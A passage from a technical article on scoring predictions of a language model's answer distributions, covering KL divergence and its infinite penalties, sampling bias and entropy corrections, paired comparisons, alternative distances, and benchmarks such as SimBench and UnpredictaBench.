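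An evaluator can tell predictors in advance that giving zero probability to an answer that occurs gets an infinite score, and let them smooth their own predictions. If some predictors can't follow this instruction, clipping predictions at a floor announced beforehand is a reasonable alternative for yes/no questions. Publishing the scores for two or three floors, along with the number of zero predictions that failed, would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of floor.

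### The hypersensitivity dispute

Forecasting researchers have long disagreed about whether such strong penalties are a flaw. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that there are infinitely many strictly proper scores and that they differ considerably, so requiring a score to be strictly proper can't resolve the disagreement.

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, called the log score hypersensitive and defended the quadratic score, which uses squared differences. The 1% example illustrates his objection. Predictions of one in a million and one in a billion both amount to predicting that the behaviour won't happen, but the KL divergence is 0.082 for the first and 0.151 for the second. That gap of 0.069 is almost three times the penalty for predicting 5%. The squared errors of the two predictions are practically identical.

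Selten also wanted a score to be *neutral*. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, explains this as symmetry: the expected loss from predicting Q when the truth is P should equal the loss from predicting P when the truth is Q. Selten proved that only the quadratic score satisfies this requirement, extending Savage's result for yes/no questions. Under KL divergence, predicting 0.01% when the truth is 1% gives a loss of 0.036 nats, but predicting 1% when the truth is 0.01% gives a loss of 0.009. If two researchers predict these two rates and one of them is right, the one who predicted the lower rate risks about four times the loss if wrong.

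Roulston and Smith defend the penalty by questioning whether a forecaster can ever justify giving an outcome zero probability. Forecasts come from imperfect models and a limited number of runs, so a forecaster who gives a zero has usually described something improbable as impossible. They cite *Cromwell's rule*, the principle that forecasters should never give zero probability to anything that isn't impossible. It is named after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in a letter to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

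Following Cromwell's rule also does little harm to the score. Raising a prediction from 0.0001% to 0.1% increases the KL divergence by 0.001 nats if the behaviour never occurs, and reduces it by 0.068 nats if the true rate is 1%. The higher prediction gives a better score on average if there is even a 1.5% chance that the rate is 1% rather than zero.

Their other argument is about betting, and it applies to ordinary probabilities too. Suppose an event has a true probability of 25%, one forecaster says 5% and another says 47.5%. The first forecast is closer and has the better quadratic score, but the second has the better log score, with a KL divergence of 0.107 against 0.225. If the first forecaster becomes a bookmaker and sets odds at 5%, a gambler who divides her money according to the second forecast will tend to multiply it by more than 100,000 over 100 bets. The bookmaker would go bankrupt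 despite having the better quadratic score, though this matters less to an evaluator whose losses don't compound.

*scoring rules* raises the practical worry that fear of the log score's penalties may make forecasters too cautious. Bickel calculated how far risk-averse forecasters would distort the probabilities they report under several scores. The largest distortion was usually smaller under the log score than under the quadratic score, and in one example with two possible answers it was about three percentage points. But the quadratic score caused less distortion when the forecaster's probability was close to 0 or 1, so this defence of the log score is weakest for rare behaviour.

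### Both arguments applied to harmful behaviour

Whether 5% or 0.01% is the better prediction of a 1% rate depends on the threshold above which a developer would hold back the model. The 0.01% prediction misleads developers with thresholds between 0.01% and 1%, who release a model they should have held back. The 5% prediction misleads developers with thresholds between 1% and 5%, who hold back a model they could have released. The 5% prediction gets the worse quadratic score because the second range is wider, but the 0.01% prediction gets the worse log score because the log score gives extra weight to low thresholds.

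For a behaviour such as leaking confidential information or helping with an attack, most developers would set the threshold well below 1%, so the log score's ranking is more useful. For a minor fault, such as replies that are too formal, a developer might tolerate a few per cent, so Selten's preference for the quadratic score makes more sense. His neutrality requirement is also hard to defend for dangerous behaviour, because missing a real danger and raising a false alarm are rarely equally harmful.

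A prediction of 0% for a behaviour that then occurs deserves a heavy penalty, because a developer who reads 0% may decide that the model needs no monitoring for that behaviour. The case for an *infinite* penalty is weaker. An infinite penalty implies that no number of good predictions could make up for one such error, and hardly anyone chooses forecasters that way. It also prevents comparison between two predictors that have each made one such error. If the zero came from rounding or from a small number of guesses, the penalty mostly reflects the format of the prediction.

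Neither side of the dispute has a good way to score predictions of behaviour that occurs once in a million responses. KL divergence barely penalises a prediction of one in a billion, even though the defenders' warning about calling the improbable impossible seems most relevant here. The quadratic score is even less sensitive, with a squared error of about 10⁻¹². An evaluator who cares about such behaviour has to give it extra weight.

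Parulekar and Liu weight each behaviour according to its true rate. In the version closest to KL divergence, they divide the score by the rate, which turns a score of 0.000006 into about 6. They point out that a predictor that knows the true rates still does best by reporting them. But an unsure predictor no longer does best by reporting the mean of its beliefs. If it gives 90% probability to a rate of 0.1% and 10% to a rate of 50%, its best report is 0.11% instead of the mean of 5.1%, because the weighting shrinks the penalty when the behaviour turns out to be common.

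The evaluator can avoid this problem by weighting behaviours according to how harmful they are and fixing those weights before measuring anything. But the weights have to apply to whole questions, not to individual answers within the KL sum. Suppose a harmful answer has a true rate of 1% and the evaluator multiplies its term by 100. A predictor would then get its best score by reporting about 50%. If the evaluator instead asks a separate yes/no question about the harmful behaviour and multiplies that question's entire KL divergence by 100, reporting 1% still gets the best score.

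## Estimating the score from a limited number of samples

Most of the examples so far assumed that the evaluator knows the target model's true distribution. An evaluator who can only count sampled answers has to estimate it, and errors in that estimate raise the KL divergence on average, even for a perfect predictor.

### Why small samples raise the score

Suppose the target model answers yes 80% of the time, a predictor says 80%, and the evaluator runs the prompt ten times. Eight yeses give a score of zero, but the chance of getting exactly eight is 30%. Seven yeses give 0.028 nats, nine give 0.037 and ten give 0.223. No result gives a negative score to offset these, so even this exactly correct prediction scores 0.057 nats on average.

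To see where the 0.057 comes from, write P̂ for the measured frequencies and E for the average over many repetitions of the whole measurement. The frequencies are right on average, so the cross-entropy is too. The entropy is not. Its curve bends downwards, so chance deviations in either direction lower it on average, and with a single run the measured entropy is always zero. KL divergence is cross-entropy minus entropy, so

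E[D(P̂‖Q)] = H(P, Q) − E[H(P̂)] = D(P‖Q) + ( H(P) − E[H(P̂)] )

The last bracket is the bias. In the example, the true entropy is 0.500 and the measured entropy averages 0.443, which leaves 0.057.

If Q equals P, the true KL divergence is zero, so the bias is also the average score of a perfect predictor, E[D(P̂‖P)]. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, uses this to derive its approximate size. For small deviations,

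D(P̂‖P) ≈ ½ Σ (P̂(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

With n runs, the squared deviation for an answer averages P(x)(1 − P(x))/n, so each answer adds (1 − P(x))/(2n). Over K possible answers, the terms 1 − P(x) add up to K − 1, and therefore

bias ≈ (K − 1) / (2n)

With ten runs, this is 0.05 nats for a yes/no question and 0.20 nats for a question with five possible answers. In ALMANACS, the gap between GPT-4 without explanations and the "average answer" predictor on flan-alpaca was 0.05 nats, and the differences between types of explanation were mostly smaller. Mills and colleagues avoided the problem by reading token probabilities.

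### When the approximation fails

The approximation ignores how likely each answer is, so it becomes inaccurate when one answer is very rare. The table gives the exact average score of a perfect prediction on a yes/no question.

| True rate of the rarer answer | 10 runs (nats) | 100 runs (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.053 | 0.0050 |
| 20% | 0.057 | 0.0050 |
| 10% | 0.059 | 0.0051 |
| 1% | 0.024 | 0.0057 |
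| 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.0024 |
| *Approximation* | 0.050 | 0.0050 |

The approximation works well if the rarer answer is expected to appear at least about once in the sample. When the expected count is lower, the approximation overstates the bias, which is zero if the target model always gives the same answer.

It also fails when there are more possible answers than runs. With 50 equally likely answers and ten runs, it gives a bias of 2.45 nats, but Paninski proves that the bias can't exceed ln(1 + (K − 1)/n), which is 1.77 nats here. The bias is at least 1.61 nats, because the true entropy is ln 50 = 3.91 nats and the entropy measured from ten runs can't exceed ln 10 = 2.30 nats.

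### Which comparisons the bias distorts

The bias does not depend on Q, so it adds the same amount to every predictor's expected score. If two predictors face the same runs, the gap between them is

D(P̂‖Q₂) − D(P̂‖Q₁) = Σ P̂(x) ln( Q₁(x) / Q₂(x) )

The measured frequencies enter the gap between two predictors' scores only as weights, so the gap is correct on average even with one run per prompt. The worse predictor can still score better by chance, but not because of bias in the estimate.

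Comparisons across target models are much less reliable. Suppose a predictor's true KL divergence is 0.02 nats for two models, one of which nearly always gives the same answer while the other splits its answers 80 to 20. With ten runs per prompt, the estimated divergence will average about 0.02 for the first model and 0.08 for the second. A reader might conclude that the second model is harder to predict, when it is only more random. Different numbers of runs or answer categories cause the same problem.

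The bias also makes percentage reductions look smaller. A predictor that reduces the KL divergence from 0.10 to 0.02 has removed 80% of the error, but if the bias adds 0.057 to both figures, the reduction appears to be only 51%.

### Average log scores and corrected entropies

The simplest remedy is to leave out the entropy term and average the log score over the raw answers. This average is an unbiased estimate of the negative cross-entropy at any sample size. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues note that it ranks predictors in the same order as the KL divergence.

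To measure how far a predictor is from perfect, the evaluator has to estimate the target model's entropy. No entropy estimator is unbiased for every distribution (McCabe and Huang, 2026, *SENECA*), but several reduce the bias.

The *Miller–Madow correction* adds (K − 1)/(2n) to the measured entropy, which subtracts the same amount from the KL divergence. After eight yeses in ten runs, a prediction of 60% scores 0.092 before the correction and 0.042 after it. A prediction of 80% goes from 0 to −0.05. The evaluator should keep negative scores on single prompts in the average, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the upward bias.

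The evaluator also has to choose K. Paninski counts only the answers that appeared, so a sample of ten yeses gets no correction. With this choice, the correction reduces the average bias from 0.057 to about 0.013 when the true rate is 80%, but only from 0.024 to 0.019 when the true rate is 1%. Always using K = 2 would overcorrect in the 1% case, giving a bias of −0.026.

With very few runs, the correction can be larger than the effect under study. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) used five completions at each step of a model's reasoning, for which the correction can reach 0.4 nats. When possible answers far outnumber runs, the correction can produce impossible values. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied it to mutual information, a related quantity that can't be negative, and got values as low as −3.2 bits. Some more sophisticated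 corrections also failed there, but their errors were harder to notice because the values they gave were possible.

The *jackknife* recalculates the entropy with each run left out in turn and uses the changes to estimate the bias. For eight yeses and two noes, it raises the entropy from 0.500 to 0.562, slightly more than Miller–Madow does.

*Bayesian smoothing* starts from a prior belief about the distribution, usually expressed as a few imaginary answers of each kind. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, warn that the prior can almost completely determine the result when there are many possible answers. The prior can also matter a lot when there are only two. If all ten runs produce yes, the estimated entropy is 0.252 nats with one imaginary answer of each kind and 0.004 nats with a hundredth of an answer of each kind.

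An evaluator who smooths the observed frequencies should do so only in the entropy term. Suppose the true rate of yes is 80% and the evaluator adds one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the ten real answers. The smoothed frequency of yes then averages (8 + 1)/12 = 75%. If the cross-entropy uses this frequency, a predictor gets its best expected score by predicting 75% instead of 80%, so the score is no longer proper. Using the raw frequencies in the cross-entropy avoids this.

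The best estimator depends on the number of possible answers. McCabe and Huang compared methods on 72 distributions with ten samples each. The James–Stein estimator, which pulls the measured frequencies towards equal probabilities, did well when there were no more possible answers than samples. Their own method, which estimates the total probability of the answers that have not appeared, had the lowest average error when there were more possible answers than samples. For yes/no questions, the Miller–Madow estimator with 50 or more samples is usually good enough.

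If the predicted distribution also comes from counts, such as 20 guesses by a language model, the chance that a possible outcome receives no guesses makes the expected KL divergence infinite, as *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) points out. Even after smoothing, noise in the guesses adds roughly (K − 1)/(2m) nats to a good predictor's expected KL divergence for m guesses, or 0.025 here. This increase doesn't cancel when predictors are compared, so one that gives an exact percentage has an advantage over one that the evaluator sampled only 20 times.

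### How rare answers make the score noisy

Removing the bias does nothing about chance variation, which can be severe for rare answers. Suppose an answer has a true rate of 1% and a predictor gives it 0.01%. In ten runs, the answer has a 9.6% chance of appearing at all. If it appears once, its measured frequency is 10% and the predictor scores

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.0001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9999) = 0.596 nats

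Suppose a model shows a behaviour in 1% of runs, and a prediction puts the rate at 0.01%. The true KL divergence is 0.036 (using natural logarithms), but no set of ten runs can produce that score. If the behaviour doesn't appear in the ten runs, the score is 0.0001, and if it appears once, the score is about 0.60. In a test of 100 such prompts, the behaviour would appear for about ten, and those ten would account for almost all of the average score.

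Another predictor, which gives the answer a probability of 5%, has a lower true KL divergence of 0.025, but it scores worse on every prompt where the answer doesn't appear. With 20 prompts and ten runs each, the less accurate predictor gets the better average about 40% of the time, because this happens whenever the answer appears at most once in the 200 runs. The chance is still about a third with 1,000 runs in total, and falls to about 3% with 10,000.

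The average alone doesn't show how much of the total score comes from the worst few prompts. It would help to report that share and check whether the ranking stays the same without those prompts. The main result should still include them, since they may be the only evidence that a predictor underestimates a rare answer.

### Comparing predictors on the same prompts

Some prompts are hard for every predictor, so the scores of two predictors tend to rise and fall together. A *paired comparison* removes this shared variation by taking the difference between their scores on each prompt and averaging the differences.

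Suppose two predictors have average scores of 0.30 and 0.28 nats on the same 100 prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.20 across prompts, and their scores on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.9. If the evaluator treats the two averages as independent, the gap of 0.02 has a standard error of 0.028 and is too small to distinguish from noise. If the evaluator instead subtracts one predictor's score from the other's on each prompt, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.089, so the standard error falls to 0.009 and the gap is more than twice that.

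Because a few large differences can dominate the mean, many evaluators use a *bootstrap* instead of a formula. A program draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the mean difference. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval for the true difference. The program should draw whole prompts rather than single runs, because ten runs of one prompt give little information about how the predictors would do on a new one. For the same reason, it should draw prompts built from the same template together. In ALMANACS, that leaves only 15 groups of questions per topic.

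The bootstrap is unreliable for small tests. In an example with 20 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that simple bootstrap intervals contained the true difference 88% of the time instead of 95%. Rare failures make this worse. If a predictor fails badly on 1% of prompts, a test of 20 prompts has an 82% chance of including none of them, and the bootstrap can only resample prompts that are in the test.

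### Choosing the number of runs and prompts

The approximate bias gives a first estimate of how many runs the KL divergence needs. Keeping the bias below b takes about (K − 1)/(2b) runs per prompt, where K is the number of possible answers. For a limit of 0.01 nats, that is about 50 runs for a yes/no question and 200 for a question with five possible answers. Rare answers may need more. An answer with a rate of 1% needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

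For ranking predictors by log score, it is usually better to spend the budget on more prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise that comes from the choice of questions from the noise in the sampled answers. For m prompts with n runs each, the variance of the average paired difference is

σ²(prompts)/m + σ²(runs)/(nm)

where the first σ² is the variance of the true difference from prompt to prompt and the second is the variance between single runs of one prompt. If the total number of runs, nm, is fixed, the second term stays the same and only extra prompts reduce the first. Suppose the two standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.30, and the evaluator can afford 1,000 runs:

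| Prompts | Runs per prompt | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.010 |

One run per prompt is therefore best for the ranking, but the evaluator then can't estimate the entropy for any prompt. Ten or more runs per prompt make sense if good prompts are hard to write or if the score on each prompt matters.

An evaluator can use a small pilot test to estimate how many prompts are needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 7.85 × (s/δ)² prompts, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For the earlier example, with s = 0.089 and δ = 0.02, this is about 157. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a similar calculation on right-or-wrong scores from real benchmarks. With a target of 80%, the actual chance of detection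 was 80% to 83%. The calculation is less reliable for KL divergence on rare answers, because a pilot that happens to contain no badly wrong predictions will give far too low an estimate of s.

### Estimating the KL divergence of whole responses

If the target model and the predictor are both language models that provide token probabilities, the evaluator can compare their distributions over whole responses without sorting the text into categories. There are too many possible responses to sum over, but the KL divergence equals the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over responses y drawn from the target model, where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the target model and the predictor give to y. The evaluator can therefore estimate it by sampling responses from the target model, calculating the probability of each under both models, and averaging the log ratios.

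This estimate has no upward bias, because it uses the exact probability P(y) where the earlier method used a frequency. But it is noisy and can be negative. In the expense-claim example, a "yes" contributes ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.288 and a "no" contributes ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.693, so the estimate from a single run that gives "no" is −0.693.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) reduces the noise by using probabilities that the software has already computed. At each position in a sampled response, the two models assign a probability to every possible next token. The plain method uses only the probabilities of the token that the target model produced. Amini and colleagues instead calculate the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and add up these divergences over the whole response. The total is still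 right on average and is never negative.

A test of this method used GPT-2 before and after it was fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. With one response for each of 512 prompts, the estimates averaged 6.76 nats, and the method reduced their standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of responses would. The standard form of a correction popular in reinforcement learning gave estimates with a standard deviation of 2.54, because it depends on Q(y)/P(y), which can be enormous for responses that the target model rarely gives.

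Amini and colleagues also claimed to prove that their token-by-token estimate is never noisier than the plain one, but *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose the target model gives two responses, half the time each, and the predictor gives each of them a probability of 25%. Every sampled response then has a log ratio of ln 2, so the plain estimate has no noise. The token-by-token estimate can still vary, because the predictor's errors may fall on different tokens in the two responses.

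Such cases seem to be uncommon. Re and colleagues tested several pairs of models and found that the plain method had the lower variance on 1.5% of prompts, though on 12.3% for one pair. In most of these cases, combining the two estimates with a fitted weight gave lower variance than the plain method. The token-by-token method helped most when the two models were similar, so the best predictors should need the fewest samples. The method's variance was 86% of the plain method's for the GPT-2 pair with longer responses, but only 6% to 11% for successive versions of a Gemma model.

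Comparing every possible token can take a lot of memory. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes an estimate that uses less memory by calculating the exact sum for only the most likely tokens and sampling one token from the rest. This estimate equals the full KL divergence on average, unlike the token KL in Ivanova and colleagues' study, which used only the 20 most likely tokens.

Whole-response scores grow with the length of the text and are affected by every difference in wording, so a score of 6.76 nats for a film review isn't comparable to one of 0.092 nats for a yes/no answer. Calculating them also requires the target model's token probabilities. Without these, the evaluator can still rank predictors by their average log score on sampled responses, but the KL divergence remains unknown.

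## Other scores for comparing answer distributions

Evaluators can use several other scores instead of KL divergence, and many do so to avoid infinite penalties. Most of the evidence on how these scores behave comes from evaluations in which a language model predicts people's survey answers or the outcomes of a random process, rather than another model's behaviour. The scoring problem is the same, with the observed distribution P describing those answers or outcomes.

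An example with a four-point scale shows how the scores differ. Suppose an evaluator asks the target model how far it agrees that the employee should report the friend's expense claim. Over many runs, it answers "strongly agree" 60% of the time, "agree" 20%, "disagree" 10% and "strongly disagree" 10%. In the same order, prediction C is 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, and prediction D is 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%. Both predictions are 10 percentage points too low on "strongly agree", but C adds those points to "agree" and D adds them to "strongly disagree".

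| Score (lower is better) | Prediction C | Prediction D |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Squared error | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.0073 | 0.0108 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0073 | 0.0109 |
| Wasserstein distance (steps) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.01 | 0.03 |

KL divergence gives C the better score because raising 20% to 30% is a smaller proportional change than raising 10% to 20%. The closeness of "agree" to "strongly agree" has no effect on the score. A prediction that moved the 10 points to "disagree" would score 0.040, the same as D, although it is closer to the truth on the scale than D is. If the target model had answered "agree" 10% of the time and "strongly disagree" 20%, the KL divergences of the two errors would swap, and the move to the far end of the scale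 would get the better score.

### Total variation distance and squared error

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance is the largest error in the predicted probability of any answer or group of answers, and it runs from 0 to 1. At a distance of 0.1, no such probability is off by more than 10 percentage points. C and D tie because a misplaced percentage point counts the same whichever answers it affects.

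Squared error is Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² and runs from 0 to 2. For a yes/no question, it is twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of yes. It also scores C and D equally. Unlike total variation distance, it penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones with the same total. For example, ten answers that are each off by 1 percentage point and two answers that are each off by 5 both give a total variation distance of 0.05, but the squared error is 0.001 for the ten small errors and 0.005 for the two large ones.

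The *Brier score* is the squared error between the prediction and a distribution that puts 100% on the answer that occurred. Over many runs, its average equals the prediction's squared error against P plus 1 − Σ P(x)², a term that depends only on the target model's randomness. In the example that term is 0.58, so C and D both average 0.60. The term corresponds to entropy in the log score.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance

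The Jensen–Shannon divergence first averages the two distributions, M = (P + Q)/2, and then measures how far each is from the average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average amount of information an answer gives about its source when a fair coin toss decides whether to draw it from the target model or from the prediction. It ranges from 0 to the information in the toss itself, which is ln 2 (about 0.693) nats, or 1 bit. Some papers use nats and others use bits, so a published figure is ambiguous unless the paper states the unit.

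The squared Hellinger distance also runs from 0 to 1:

H²(P, Q) = 1 − Σ √( P(x) Q(x) )

Both scores are about a quarter of the KL divergence when the two distributions are close, as the table shows for C and D, so an evaluator comparing good predictions will usually get the same ranking from all three. If the predictor gives an answer far too little probability, KL divergence can be much more than four times either score, because only KL divergence has no upper limit.

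### Scores for ordered answers

The scores so far don't depend on the order of the answers. Two others use *cumulative* probabilities, meaning the probability of an answer at or below each point on the scale. In the example, the observed cumulative probabilities are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%. For C they are 50%, 80%, 90% and 100%, and for D they are 50%, 70%, 80% and 100%.

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the sum of the absolute differences between two cumulative distributions. It equals the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The distance is 0.1 for C, where 0.1 of the probability moves one step, and 0.3 for D, where 0.1 moves three steps. The maximum on a four-point scale is 3.

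The ranked probability score adds the squared differences instead, which gives 0.01 for C and 0.03 for D. This is the same as scoring the prediction on three yes/no questions (is the answer "strongly agree", is it at least "agree", is it anything but "strongly disagree") and adding the squared errors. Some versions divide the total by the number of questions.

Both scores treat every step on the scale as equally large. An evaluator who considers the step from "agree" to "disagree" more important than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can give the middle question more weight. Refusals have no place on the scale, so the evaluator can score them with a separate yes/no question, apply the ordered score only to the remaining answers, and report how often the target model refused.

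### Which scores are proper

If the evaluator and the predictor both know P exactly, reporting P gets the best result on every score here. When the evaluator has only sampled answers, the best report can differ between scores. The table shows what a predictor should report for a yes/no question if the true rate is 80% and the evaluator scores each answer separately. It also shows the penalty for predicting 0% when the true rate is 1%.

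| Score | Range on a four-point scale | Best report when the truth is 80% | Penalty for predicting 0% when the truth is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0 to infinity | 80% | infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.010 |
| Squared error | 0 to 2 | 80% | 0.0002 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 to 0.693 | 94% | 0.0035 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0 to 1 | 94% | 0.0050 |
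| Wasserstein distance | 0 to 3 | 100% | 0.010 |
| Ranked probability score | 0 to 3 | 80% | 0.0001 |

Only KL divergence, squared error and the ranked probability score are proper. The others reward exaggerated predictions, though less as the number of runs per prompt grows.

As the last column shows, scores that avoid infinite penalties barely penalise a predictor for ignoring a rare answer. In the earlier example of a 1% rate, KL divergence favoured a prediction of 5% over one of 0.01%. Every other score in the table favours the 0.01% prediction.

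The Wasserstein distance can reward false certainty when it compares a prediction with a single answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked language models to predict how individual people had answered survey questions. One of their scores, chosen to give partial credit for near misses, is the expected number of steps between the prediction and the person's actual answer. Suppose people's answers follow the 60%, 20%, 10%, 10% distribution. Predicting exactly that gives an average distance of 0.98 steps, while predicting "strongly agree" with 100% certainty gives 0.70. Lower is better, so this score favours the certain prediction. The ranked probability score also gives partial credit, but it favours the true distribution, which scores 0.49 against 0.70 for the certain prediction.

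### SimBench: total variation as a score out of 100

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested how well language models predict the answers of groups of people. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. A model reads a description of the group and a multiple-choice question, and states the percentage of the group that would choose each option. (For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, they read token probabilities instead.)

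The SimBench score compares the model's total variation distance with that of a uniform prediction U, which gives every option the same probability:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform one scores 0, and anything worse than uniform gets a negative score. In the four-point example, the uniform prediction has a distance of 0.35 and C and D each have a distance of 0.10, so C and D both score 100 × (1 − 0.10/0.35) = 71.

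This formula fails when people's answers are nearly uniform. If 52% of people say yes and the model predicts 60%, the model is 8 points off and the uniform prediction is 2 points off, for a score of −300. If people split exactly evenly, the formula divides by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the uniform prediction's average distance from people's answers over the whole dataset. With a dataset average of 0.35, the same 8-point error scores 77. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) gave only the single-question formula in the first version of the paper, but the best result was the same in both versions, so the later version probably corrected the description and not the calculation.

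Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved that best result, 40.80. Its average total variation distance was 0.191, compared with 0.348 for the uniform prediction. Scores ranged from 78 on one dataset to −38 on a set of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Ten of the 45 models scored below zero overall.

The best model's score of 40.80 means that its error is about 59% as large as the error of a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues say the score means that the model's predictions are closer to uniform than to the human answers, but that doesn't follow, because the score doesn't measure how far the predictions are from uniform. For example, if 60% of people say yes and the model predicts 66%, the formula for single questions gives 40, even though the prediction is 6 points from the human answer and 16 points from uniform.

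They chose total variation because it is symmetric, bounded, easy to interpret and finite when a model gives zero probability to an option that people choose. The last reason is strong here, because the prompt asks for whole-number percentages, so a model has to round 0.4% down to 0. Symmetry is a weaker reason, because the model's answers are always treated as predictions of the human answers.

Total variation gives no credit for a near miss, although many SimBench questions have ordered answers. It is also an improper score, so it can reward predicting 0% for an uncommon answer when samples are small, and two SimBench datasets include groups of as few as ten people.

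### Squared error as a number of respondents

Hu and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report results for more recent models in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, using 961 questions from seven survey programmes, six of which are also in SimBench. They use squared error and object to abstract distances because a survey organiser can't tell from a distance of 0.02 how many interviews a prediction could replace.

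To convert squared error into interviews, they start from the error of a real survey. If n randomly chosen people answer a question, the expected squared error of the measured shares is

V/n, where V = Σ P(x)(1 − P(x))

A prediction with squared error G is therefore as accurate as r = V/G people. Bang and colleagues average V and G over many questions before dividing, because one question provides little evidence about a predictor.

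The same conversion works for a target model, with runs in place of people. In the four-point example, V is 0.58 and the squared error of C and D is 0.02, so predictions of this quality are worth 29 runs. An evaluator can also combine predictions with real answers. With ten runs, counting each prediction as 29 extra answers gives an estimate as accurate, on average, as one from 39 runs. The evaluator shouldn't use the combined estimate to score the predictor that contributed to it.

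On the seven survey programmes, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23 respondents and GPT-6 Astra 21, while a uniform prediction, which gives every answer an equal share, was worth 4. The mean squared error of Claude Fable 5.2 was therefore about 17% of the uniform prediction's. Its typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, was about 42% of the uniform prediction's, which would be somewhere near 60 on SimBench's scale. This is only roughly comparable with the earlier 40.80, because SimBench also includes moral dilemmas and gambles, on which models did worse than on surveys. Some of the survey results were also public before the models were trained. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from one well-known American survey, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

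A few bad predictions can dominate an average squared error. For the best model, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of the total squared error. On three quarters of the questions, the model did better than 23 respondents would have. Total variation distance would give the large misses less weight. An evaluator who cares about typical accuracy may want the median error as well as the number of respondents.

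Squared error has another advantage over KL divergence, which is that it has an exact correction for sampling noise. When the observed distribution comes from a sample, sampling raises the expected squared error by exactly V/n, and the evaluator can estimate that amount without bias from the sample itself. Bang and colleagues subtract this estimate for some of their polls.

Researchers also score newer models by absolute error. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports a normalised mean absolute error between simulated and real answer distributions of 0.0755 for its model, Chiron, and 0.1248 to 0.1638 for the comparison models. The paper also tests whether Chiron reproduces the size and direction of experimental effects. A model could match the overall shares of answers fairly well and still get the difference between two experimental groups wrong.

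### UnpredictaBench: testing samples instead of stated probabilities

*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether language models can imitate random processes. In a typical question, the model has to give one random draw from a named distribution, or one possible output of a short program that uses random numbers. The model answers each of the 448 questions 100 times, without ever stating probabilities, and the evaluator compares those answers with 10,000 draws from the true process.

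Most of the answers are numbers, many with decimals, so two runs may never give exactly the same value. To use KL divergence, the evaluator would have to sort the values into bins or fit a smooth curve to them, which the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* doesn't require. The test finds the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the two samples and calculates how likely a gap that large would be if both samples came from the same distribution. A model passes a question if this probability is at least 0.0001, and its score, KS@100, is the percentage of questions it passes.

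The best model, Nemotron 3 Super 120B, passed 32.64% of the questions. GPT-4o passed 23.90%, GPT-5.4 15.18% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.70%. Some models represented the distribution roughly correctly but kept giving the same few values, while others represented the distribution itself incorrectly.

These low scores are more striking because the test is lenient. With 100 samples, by the usual approximation, a model fails only if the largest cumulative gap exceeds about 22 percentage points. C and D both have a largest gap of 10 points, so a model that answered according to either of them would nearly always pass. With 1,000 samples, the limit falls to about 7 points and both would usually fail. With only two samples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.76% of the questions. A KS@100 score is therefore comparable only with other scores based on 100 samples.

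A pass/fail test also discards the size of the error. A model with a gap of 25 points and one with a gap of 90 points both fail. Rare outcomes can hardly affect the result, because leaving out a 1% outcome shifts the cumulative shares by only 1 point. KS@100 works well for testing whether a model can pass as a random number generator, but much less well for ranking predictors that all make moderate errors.

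The test needs a single number for each answer, but 20 questions ask for a random shuffle of a list. Abaskohi and colleagues reduce each shuffle to a number that depends only on which item comes first. A model that picked the first item at random and always left the others in their original order would pass, even though it would never produce most of the possible shuffles.

### Comparisons on the same predictions

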